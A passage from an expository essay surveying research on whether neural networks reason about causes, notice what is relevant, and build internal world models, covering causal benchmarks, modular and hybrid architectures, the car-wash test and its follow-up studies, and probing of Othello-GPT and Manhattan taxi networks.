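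Pearl asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by a firing squad of two riflemen would have lived if the first had held his fire, when either shot alone would have killed him. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly explained that the second rifleman would still have killed him. But Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model and would have to start from scratch on a problem with the same structure about inoculations, though he didn't report testing this. It is also unclear what a network that has read about an experiment elsewhere can predict about a road where nobody has run one.

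A machine can also run its own experiments. If it switches the lights off at random times, it will soon find out which model is right. The times need to be random because a machine that turned the lights off only in clear weather would see fewer accidents in those hours and wrongly conclude that the lights had been causing them.

Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a machine that has tried moves A and B in many games of chess can learn which works better, but can infer nothing about a third move or about doing A and B together. This is true of a machine that only keeps a table of results. Trained networks regularly choose good moves in positions they have never encountered, so "nothing" is too strong, but Pearl is right that trying A and B separately isn't enough to establish their combined effect.

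### Testing language models on causes

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, turned Pearl's three levels into yes-or-no questions, with the necessary probabilities stated in words. Guessing would get about 50% right. GPT-4 got 62%, and 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal calculation.

Some newer tests examine how well a model reads about causes more than how well it discovers them. In *METER* (2026), a model reads a passage that sets out causal relations, then predicts how a new event would change the outcome. If the passage describes a blocked artery, for example, the model has to infer that a procedure would clear the blockage and restore blood flow. For counterfactual questions, it predicts what would have happened if a past event had been different. These questions require several steps of reasoning, but the passage supplies the causal rules, so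 success doesn't show that a model could work out whether fog or glare was responsible.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests a harder skill, full counterfactual reasoning. The model has to infer the hidden facts from what happened (there was probably fog), change one thing (the lights were off), and predict the result with those hidden facts kept in place. Many tests leave out the first step, which reduces the question to an ordinary intervention. This test uses short computer programs and mathematics problems in which the model has to work out a hidden value first. Leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o4-mini, were 25% to 40% less accurate on these questions than on the corresponding interventions.

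Training narrowed the gap. Smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of stronger ones got better at familiar kinds of program but worse at unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning improved them on both, and on mathematics problems that were not part of the training. This result supports the view that ordinary networks will learn causal reasoning from enough graded tasks.

Khurram Yamin, Gaurav Ghosal and Bryan Wilder found a different weakness in 2025. When a question asked models to suppose something contrary to what they had learned, they often ignored the supposition and answered from memory. The models in the study, such as o4-mini, are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Recent work has also moved towards more realistic problems. *InterveneBench* (2026) is about interventions in real social systems and how to design studies that measure them. *ACED-Bench* (2026) is about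 how AI agents acquire causal evidence and act on it, which is closer to the problem of the warning lights.

### Structure inside the network

Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), want to keep neural networks but change how they are organised. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some explanations to others that fit the data equally well. They argue, in part, that a change in the world usually affects only a few mechanisms. When a road freezes, the tyres' grip changes, while cars, children and footballs behave much as before. A network that kept these mechanisms in separate modules would only have to correct the grip module.

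**Object slots** are lists of numbers that a network uses to represent the separate objects in a scene. In Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues published in 2020, the network first turns a picture into a grid of feature lists, one for each small region. A handful of slots start with random values. The network then divides each region's attention among the slots according to how well they match it. If there are two slots, and a region on a ball scores 2 with one and 0 with the other, the shares are e² / (e² + 1) = 88% and 12%. The network then updates each slot using an average of the regions, weighted by the slot's share of each. These steps are usually repeated three times. Because the shares for a region add up to 100%, the slots compete, and each tends to end up with one object. The network is trained to reconstruct the picture from all the slots together, so nobody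 has to label the objects.

A Slot Attention network trained on simple scenes with up to six objects could still separate the objects in scenes with up to ten, given extra slots. The method worked poorly on ordinary photographs until 2022, when Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues had the slots reconstruct the features of a large pre-trained network instead of the pixels. The built-in slots then depended on a general network that had learned from a great many pictures.

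**Graph networks** start from a list of objects and compute how they affect one another. In Interaction Networks, by Peter Battaglia and colleagues at DeepMind (2016), one small network f computes the effect of each object on each other object, and a second network g updates every object:

effect of j on i = f(object j, object i, their relation),

new state of i = g(object i, the sum of all effects on i).

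Three balls give 6 ordered pairs and twelve balls give 132, and the network uses the same function f for all of them. After training on systems of one size, it could therefore simulate larger and smaller ones. This is a version of Marcus's point about variables, since f has places for "object i" and "object j" that any object can fill. But the simulator supplied the objects and their relations, and working these out is much of the problem on a real street.

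**Modular recurrent networks** split their state among several small recurrent networks, each with its own weights. In Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, by Goyal, Alex Lamb and colleagues (2019), every module compares its state with the input at each step. Only the modules with the strongest match update, then exchange information through attention. The others keep their states unchanged. In one test the network had to memorise a sequence, wait through 50 blank steps and repeat it. When the researchers lengthened the wait to 200 steps, the modular network still repeated the sequence correctly, but an LSTM did not. The modules that held the sequence had not updated during the blank steps. The task is artificial, and a language model can also handle a delay by writing a note into its own input.

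### Joining a network to a reasoner

A hybrid system combines a neural network with a conventional program that follows explicit rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes one by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes. To decide whether the rubber object is behind the green one, a neural network identifies the objects, and a symbolic program finds the green one, selects whatever is behind it and checks for rubber. According to Mao, a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs only 10% as many and reaches 92% with 1%. This is strong evidence that the right structure reduces the data needed when people have already decided which properties and relations matter.

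A language model can also write the program itself. In the courier's problem it might write max(9:10, 9:30) + 20 minutes, and the computer would return 9:50 with no arithmetic mistakes. The model could still write the wrong program, for example one that ignores the fact that the cake isn't ready until 9:30. Some recent agents go further and write the rules of an unfamiliar game as code.

Other hybrids search for solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) has a rule-based engine that derives everything that follows from a geometry problem's premises. If that doesn't complete the proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) built a system that searches for a short program that could have drawn a handwritten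 character, stroke by stroke. Given one example each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, it misclassified 3.3% of new drawings. People misclassified 4.5%, and a convolutional network built for such comparisons misclassified 8%.

*A Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agent with a Mind's Eye* (de Penning, den Hollander and colleagues, 2012) describes an early hybrid system designed to reason about actions in video. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted machines that could recognise actions in a scene as well as objects. Image-processing software found the people and cars and estimated, for each frame, the probability of properties such as "moving fast". A recurrent network then calculated the probability of various hypotheses from these properties and from its hypotheses about the previous frame. It chose likely hypotheses and ran in reverse to find which actions they implied. Training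 reduced the mismatch between what the hypotheses implied and what the system had observed. Software could also translate each hypothesis into a logical rule.

At recognising 48 actions, the system scored 0.40 on a measure that penalises both missed and false recognitions, compared with 0.58 for an average person, even though some of the test clips had been in its training set. It did badly on rarer actions such as digging and kicking. It also had to describe what had happened while the camera was blacked out or something blocked its view. For these clips, 39% of the combinations of verb, subject and object in its descriptions also appeared in at least one person's description, the same share as for clips without gaps. The system did not predict the effects of possible actions. Its rules were also less readable than the word "rules" suggests. One combined a few intelligible conditions, such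 as fast movement and chasing, with 33 hypotheses about the previous frame.

### More computation or more structure

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known reply to this view. Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into machines, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, later overtake these machines. In chess, massive search beat programs based on human knowledge of the game. Sutton told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

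Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common sense as logical rules, is a good example of what he warns against. It now has more than 25 million rules, but rules such as "people love their children" have exceptions. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist who uses symbolic methods herself, told *Nature* that turning common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea.

In *The New Associationism*, a philosopher's account of what AI suggests about human learning, Rothschild (2026) argues that the old case for networks being too weak for structured thought has nearly collapsed. In 2002 it was possible to write that there were "principled reasons" why networks could not achieve such thought. Rothschild calls this "no longer plausible", and his examples of what networks can now do include mathematical olympiads and poetry. He adds that these successes also depended on network designs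 that go far beyond a general ability to form associations.

Convolution is the clearest case. A layer that connected each of the 10,000 pixels in a small picture to each of 10,000 units would need 100 million weights. A convolution slides one filter of perhaps nine weights across the picture, on the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. In the 2018 essay, Marcus praised convolution as an incredibly powerful tool. Attention also uses the same weights at every position, and it finds information by its content, so a model can look up "9:30" wherever the courier's problem mentions it. This comes close to binding a value to a variable.

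But structure that helps with little data can become a restriction with more. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer, which assumes much less about pictures than a convolutional network, to image recognition. Trained on about 1.3 million pictures, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million, it did as well or better. Mao's hybrid likewise had its largest advantage when examples were few. So Sutton's argument is strongest where data are plentiful, and weaker for rare events such as accidents.

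The success of coding agents has reopened the dispute. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), points to leaked source code from Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a central file of 3,167 lines contains 486 branch points of ordinary if-then logic. He considers this proof that developers have adopted hybrids of neural networks and rules, and says that Claude Code's advantage comes from this design rather than from scale. Claude Code is a hybrid, as he says, since a harness of rule-based software surrounds the model and runs the commands it chooses. But he doesn't compare it with the same harness around a weaker model, or with the same model in a simpler harness, so his evidence can't establish whether the advantage comes from the model or the harness. The if-then rules also govern how the program operates and contain no theory of what a change to somebody's code will do,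 so the model has to predict the effects or run the code to find out.

Sutton and Marcus therefore disagree more in principle than they do about many of the systems that work. Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a search through legal moves, and search is one of Sutton's two general methods. The built-in structure that has lasted tends to be very general, such as the assumption that the same operation is useful at every position in a text or picture. More specific knowledge, such as whether fog or glare causes the accidents on one road, still has to come from an experiment or from somebody who already knows.

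## Whether machines can notice what matters in a situation

In the warning lights example, somebody had already decided which facts to consider. The records could also have listed the colour of every passing car and the height of the grass on the verge. A person ignores such details and soon thinks of the weather. The most sceptical critics of AI hold that seeing what is relevant is the core of understanding, and that a machine cannot get this ability from rules or from patterns in data.

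### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when researchers wrote down what a robot knew as statements in logic. Programmers had to state what each action left unchanged as well as what it changed. A rule saying that a cup is on the table after the robot moves it there doesn't imply that the kettle is still on the shelf or that the door is still shut, so each fact the action leaves alone needs its own rule. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need nearly 100,000 rules about things that stay the same.

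Logicians largely dealt with this by adding a general principle that facts persist unless some action changes them. Philosophers saw a deeper difficulty, which Daniel Dennett illustrated in 1984 with a story about a robot. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. When the bomb explodes, this robot has just finished proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next robot sorts relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and it is still listing things to ignore when its bomb explodes.

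McCarthy pointed out a related problem, that somebody can always think of one more precondition for an action. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) notes that the philosopher Jerry Fodor considered the frame problem a deep barrier to general cognition.

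Only hand-written logic needs thousands of rules about which facts stay unchanged. A trained network has no list of facts to go through, and it produces its next word after a fixed amount of computation, so it will not get stuck proving irrelevant facts. It can still overlook something that matters, as the first robot overlooked the bomb on the wagon. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that learned models have a "prediction frame problem" because they are tied to the data and symbols of their training and cannot take in new ones as they come up. This is too strong, since language models readily use a new word defined in the prompt, though their weights do stay fixed.

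### Dreyfus, Smith and Mitchell

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against rules in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A rule is useful only if something determines when it applies. If that is another rule, then something must determine when that rule applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress through skill, which rests on having a body, needs and shared customs. For example, someone who comes into a room to sit down doesn't review the facts about chairs.

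The regress argument is about explicit rules, and Dreyfus was more sympathetic to neural networks, but he had a different objection to them. Many generalisations fit the same examples, and he expected a network to generalise as we do only if it shared something like our needs, bodies and experience. He liked the story of a network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Nobody has traced the experiment, although the mistake is realistic and resembles that of Marcus's networks that always ended a number in 0. Dreyfus died in 2017, before language models had learned from billions of pages on which people describe what matters to them. Such text may teach a network much of our sense of relevance without giving it a body.

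In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation with representations. Judgment is deliberate thought by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting appropriately in it. A person with judgment knows that a belief may differ from the thing it is about, cares about the difference, and gives up the belief if the world doesn't fit it. Smith thought deep learning had improved on rule-based AI by not assuming that the world comes neatly divided into objects, but he still considered what deep networks do, such as classifying pictures, to be reckoning.

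Smith's argument therefore applies to learned networks as much as to hand-written rules. In the street example, the car brakes because someone assigned a large penalty to hitting a child, but nothing is at stake for the car itself. His view is hard to test, because a machine that cares about nothing might brake at exactly the same moments as a careful driver.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell aimed her argument at deep learning in particular. In articles from 2018 and 2020, she borrowed the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota and wrote that systems of the time made mistakes no person would make, such as misreading a picture after a tiny change to it. She argued that they made these mistakes because they lacked people's intuitive knowledge of objects and other minds, and people's ability to abstract and draw analogies. She didn't claim that machines could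 never cross the barrier. Her argument rests on how machines fail, so better results would weaken it, but they would do little to weaken Smith's.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 tests for an oversight like the one in the bomb-on-the-wagon example. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 m away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

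Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Asked once, 11 models correctly chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models), 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right.

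Most of the wrong answers correctly pointed out that 50 m is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model sometimes recommended driving, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

The company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Since nearly three in ten people got it wrong, the question is harder than it looks, at least for somebody tapping one of two buttons.

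Later results suggest that written reasoning helps. The blogger chorrocks reported in *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026) that OpenAI's GPT models all failed a version of the question with reasoning switched off, and that all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Among single answers that Opper published later, GPT-5.5 recommended walking and Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving. Published retests don't seem to cover the models released in autumn 2026. A new retest would be hard to interpret, because the answer may have been in their training data.

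### A condition that shifts the answer

Even without that problem, a right answer to one question is weak evidence that a model understands the situation. A model may recommend driving because it has noticed that the car has to be there, or because driving is its safe answer to every question of this kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Model Says Walk*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, by removing the need for the car. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that understands the situation should switch to walking.

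Their first experiment varied the distance. For seven models with public weights, they calculated

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

from the probabilities that the model gave to each word as its immediate answer. A positive score favours walking. They did this at 14 distances between 10 m and 100 km, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If the unstated condition governed the decision, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and roughly constant. Instead it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score, only from a lower starting point. These are three of the seven models:

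| Model | Score, coffee shop 10 m away | Score, car wash 10 m away | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers to drive for coffee | The same for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 m, Qwen3-32B gives "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive" for the car wash (e^4.9 ≈ 134). The need for the car lowers the log-odds of walking by 3.5, which is far too little, and even at 1 km the model still favours walking, which would leave the car behind. GPT-OSS-120B is right at every distance, but mainly because it has little initial bias toward walking. If that bias had been as strong as Qwen3-32B's, a shift of the same size would have left it with the wrong answer.

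Li and colleagues conclude that the condition shifts the decision without controlling it. This is convincing for the six models that recommended walking, but it is less clearly a criticism of GPT-OSS-120B, since a person could also be surer about driving 20 km than about driving 50 m and be right about both. The models also could not write anything before answering, so the sweeps test a single pass through the network. In a similar experiment, where a cheaper shop could not provide the service needed, the condition shifted the decision enough for five of six models to answer correctly at every price.

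The researchers wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to measure how widespread such failures were. In each of its 500 questions, an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, competes with an unstated condition. Fourteen models answered 84.2% of the questions correctly on average when the condition applied. They averaged only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, and between 82% and 93% on other kinds of condition, such as a service that the shop doesn't offer.

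When the researchers rewrote the questions to remove the condition, average accuracy fell to 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse. Some of the models' earlier right answers may have come from a tendency to choose the careful option. The HOB results don't establish this, because the rewritten questions differed from the originals by about ten words on average, and something else in the wording could have caused the drop.

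### The paired test

CORE-100, the controlled version, consists of 100 everyday scenarios, each with an "Active" form in which the condition applies and a "Removed" form in which it doesn't. The two forms differ in one fact, usually by a couple of words. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, so carrying it changes from impossible to sensible. Five people judged each form without seeing the other, and Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer and the answer differed between the two forms. They fixed the scenarios before testing any model on them. Ten models then answered each question seven times, choosing between two options.

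The main measure is selectivity,

S = P(A) − P(R),

where P(A) is how often the model picks the careful option when the condition applies, and P(R) is how often it picks the same option when the condition is absent. GPT-5.4 picked it 92% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second, so S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A perfect model would score 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that ignores the condition would score 0.

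| | P(A) | P(R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

An ordinary test contains only questions in which the condition applies, so its score is P(A). A model that always chose the careful option would get 100% on such a test while ignoring the situation, and its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0. GPT-5.4's accuracy over both halves of the pairs is (0.92 + 0.69)/2, or about 80%, compared with 92% on the ordinary test. The ordinary score was too high for all ten models, because all of them applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by the ordinary score but fourth by selectivity.

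DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the people did. The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the model's score (0.82 to 0.92). The researchers acknowledge that the human score is somewhat too high, because they used the same ratings to choose the test scenarios. Still, a system trained on patterns in text usually noticed the relevant fact and usually ignored it once it stopped being relevant, which counts against the claim that training can't produce any sense of relevance. A follower of Dreyfus could answer that a person had already done most of the selecting by reducing each situation to a few sentences and two options.

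The original failure persisted in the better test. In scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, the ten models picked the careful option 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more in other conditions. GPT-5.4 picked it 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues tried three popular prompting methods on four models, telling them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Listing the conditions did not help GPT-5.4 spot real ones and made it apply absent ones more often. An AI grader had a similar problem when the researchers told it which condition a scenario was about, marking 95 of 96 correct "Removed" answers as wrong.

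### Knowing a fact and using it

Some failures happen even though the network holds the information it needs. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple formula to read from a model's internal state whether the condition applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then took the model's internal state from a version of the question that spelled out the condition, and inserted it while the model answered the ordinary version. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer, but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The formula might have picked up some other difference in wording, so the result is only suggestive.

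*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a request cannot work. The researchers wrote 1,145 such requests, including a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 often noticed the problem but went ahead anyway in 86% of those cases. The models usually knew the relevant facts when asked about them outside the task. The researchers selected requests that made a strong model fail, so the scores don't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

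A strong competing goal can have the same effect as a distracting number. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) had models choose a direction in a burning building from a description that also mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit 67% of the time and the documents nearly all the rest of the time. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time.

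### Is the question unfair?

People usually have a reason for asking a question. Nobody who has thought about washing a car would wonder whether to walk to the car wash, so a cooperative listener may conclude that the car is already there, or that the speaker means something else. On this view, the models and the 28.5% of people who gave the same answer were making sense of a strange question.

This explanation is incomplete, because telling the model where the car is only partly fixes the problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 details that included the model of the car and where it was parked, and correct answers rose from 0% to 30% over 20 tries. A prompt that made the model describe the situation and the task before answering raised them to 85%. But in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method worked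 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 100 tries when used alone, and in 30% or fewer when it was part of a longer set of instructions.

The distance sweeps are also evidence against the objection. If the models were answering as if the car were already at the car wash, driving there would require a second car. Yet they switched to recommending driving once the distance grew, just as they did for coffee.

The strongest evidence against this objection comes from CORE-100's paired design. Both halves of a pair have the same question and the same two options, so a strange question is about equally strange in both, and at least four out of five people still found the intended answer each time. The most common error, taking unnecessary precautions, was also the opposite of the one that oddness would explain. Oddness may still contribute to the car-wash type of failure. Raters gave the scenarios only 3.6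 to 3.8 out of 5 for naturalness, and the researchers lowered their minimum from 4 to 3 because otherwise no scenario would have passed.

### Mistakes in seeing

In all of these tests, somebody had put the relevant facts into words. A machine on a street has to get them from a picture, a task deep learning was supposed to have solved.

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in leading models of November 2026 in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their calculated chance of getting all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. The scores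 are lower on this measure because small error rates add up, as they do over a long chain of reasoning.

In 8% of wrong answers, the model made a mistake resembling the car-wash answer. It either solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. But 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in the picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The objects were often partly hidden, like keys in a bunch.

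These shares come from an AI model that labelled the errors, though a second model gave almost the same figure for perception, 72%. Many visual errors were to be expected, since 58% of the questions included a picture. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam can't show how often models misread pictures in general. In the pilot of *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, many apparent failures of perception turned out to come from unclear questions. To address this problem, Kelly and colleagues checked for ambiguity and other faults and discarded 115 of 251 groups.

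The comparison with people is harder to explain away, because the models' strongest and weakest areas were the reverse of people's. On the first, larger set of questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The percentages come from partly different questions, so only the order is comparable.

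Switching from a low to a high reasoning setting raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers in a row from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This is probably because written reasoning can only work with what the network has taken from the picture. If the network's latent state doesn't record that one key lies behind another, the model can count the keys carefully and still get the wrong number.

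So the problem deep learning solved after 2012 was narrower than perception in Endsley's sense. Entrants in the ImageNet competition had to name the main object in a photograph. A controller or driver also has to see how many things there are, where they are and which way they are heading, and any mistake carries over into comprehension and projection. The best models now make few errors, and GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on only 2.2% of its tries. But looking again does not fix every error. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

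## Whether trained networks model the world or only its surface

When a model recommends walking to the car wash, its answer alone doesn't show whether it has no record of where the car is or has one and fails to use it. The difference matters for the view that ordinary networks need only more training, which holds that a network can't predict very well without tracking the facts behind the data. Researchers have tested this mostly on small worlds, such as board games, street maps and rolling balls, where they know the true state and the rules exactly.

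### What would count as evidence

A network can predict the next legal move in a game almost perfectly and have learned almost nothing about the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect 4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Any column with room left is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and records nothing about the grid will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The paper also proves that a network has recovered the rules if its list of possible next moves is exactly right after every sequence of moves, but this guarantee does not extend to a network that is only nearly right.

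So researchers look for other evidence. One method is to read the state from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. They train a small formula, called a probe, on many examples. The simplest kind is linear:

score for "black disc on this square" = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the activations and the w's and b are learned. If the probe is right about games it was not fitted to, the information is there. The researchers also have to try the probe on an untrained network, because some information about the input survives even in random activations. And a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

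Researchers can test whether a network uses the state that a probe reads from its activations by editing those activations. If the edit makes the probe read a different state, a network that relies on this information should change its output to match.

The third kind of evidence is transfer. A network that represents the state and rules of a system should be able to handle a detour, or learn to answer a new question about the system from a few examples. Freeborn (2026) combines several of these ideas in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. In his account, a system understands something if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models, and supports reliable prediction. Understanding comes in degrees, with pure memorisation at the bottom.

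### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights, to predict the next move in lists of moves. Its input never included a board or the rules. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

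A probe with one hidden layer read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, against 26.2% for the same probe on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations to flip a disc and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions were wrong on about 0.1 squares on average, compared with 2.7 without the edit. The edits worked about as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have been recalling games from its training.

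Linear probes did badly in that study, which left open the possibility that the more complicated probe was computing part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did badly because Othello-GPT records squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black, white or empty. This makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. With the new labels, a linear probe read the board accurately, and the researchers could change the predicted moves with simple linear edits. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe worked even on a version with a single layer.

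This is good evidence that training by prediction can produce an internal state that the network uses. It also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that the state is absent, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

### Two taxi networks and a detour

Two networks can predict equally well and still differ in what they have learned. An example is an imaginary town with three streets running east, three avenues running north, and a river beyond the northernmost street. A taxi has to get from the south-western corner to the north-eastern one, two blocks east and two blocks north. Every ride in the training data goes east, east, north, north.

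One network predicting a taxi's moves learns "two moves east, then two moves north". Another tracks the taxi's position and learns "go east until level with the destination, then go north". Both predict every move correctly, so their training gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Now the police close a street and send the taxi north after its first block. The taxi has made two moves, so the counting network sends it north to the last street and then north again into the river. The other network has recorded that the taxi is one block east and one block north of the start, so it sends the taxi east and then north to its destination.

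Vafa and colleagues found the same split in Manhattan. They turned its 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets into a map and generated rides as lists of compass directions, each beginning with its origin and destination. One transformer, with 89 million weights, learned from 2.9 million rides by the shortest route. Another, with 1.5 billion, learned from 91 million rides that wandered at random. Both then produced valid rides 99% of the time for new pairs of places, and the first found the actual shortest route in 97% of cases. The researchers next replaced some of each network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a way to the destination. The columns show the chance of such a detour at each turn:

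| Training rides | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route rides average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 0.99³⁸ = 68% of rides would have no detour, and the first network completed 69%. So a single detour seems to have been enough to make most affected rides fail. The second network's larger size doesn't explain why it did better, because a third network, just as large but trained on slight variations of shortest routes, completed only 3% of rides when the chance of a detour was 10%.

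Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network treats two routes to the same intersection alike. If two taxis are at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both. The shortest-route network passed this test for 10% of the places sampled and the random-ride network for 50%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's rides, it contained physically impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. They concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map.

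### A good map, unreliably used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the network trained on random rides and found an accurate map inside it. At one layer, they could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection one block from its destination, where it needed a different turn to arrive. In 200 such cases, the network gave the right turn for the new location 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used the features of random intersections. Another group of activations encoded the direction to the destination. Without these activations, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

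The network makes mistakes because it sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on this map. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its latent state, so their representations overlap. When the taxi is far from its destination on a long ride, the signal for its true position weakens. Another intersection's signal can then become the strongest, and the network outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. Vafa and colleagues' map drawing often put the network in this situation, because the pairs of places were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training rides.

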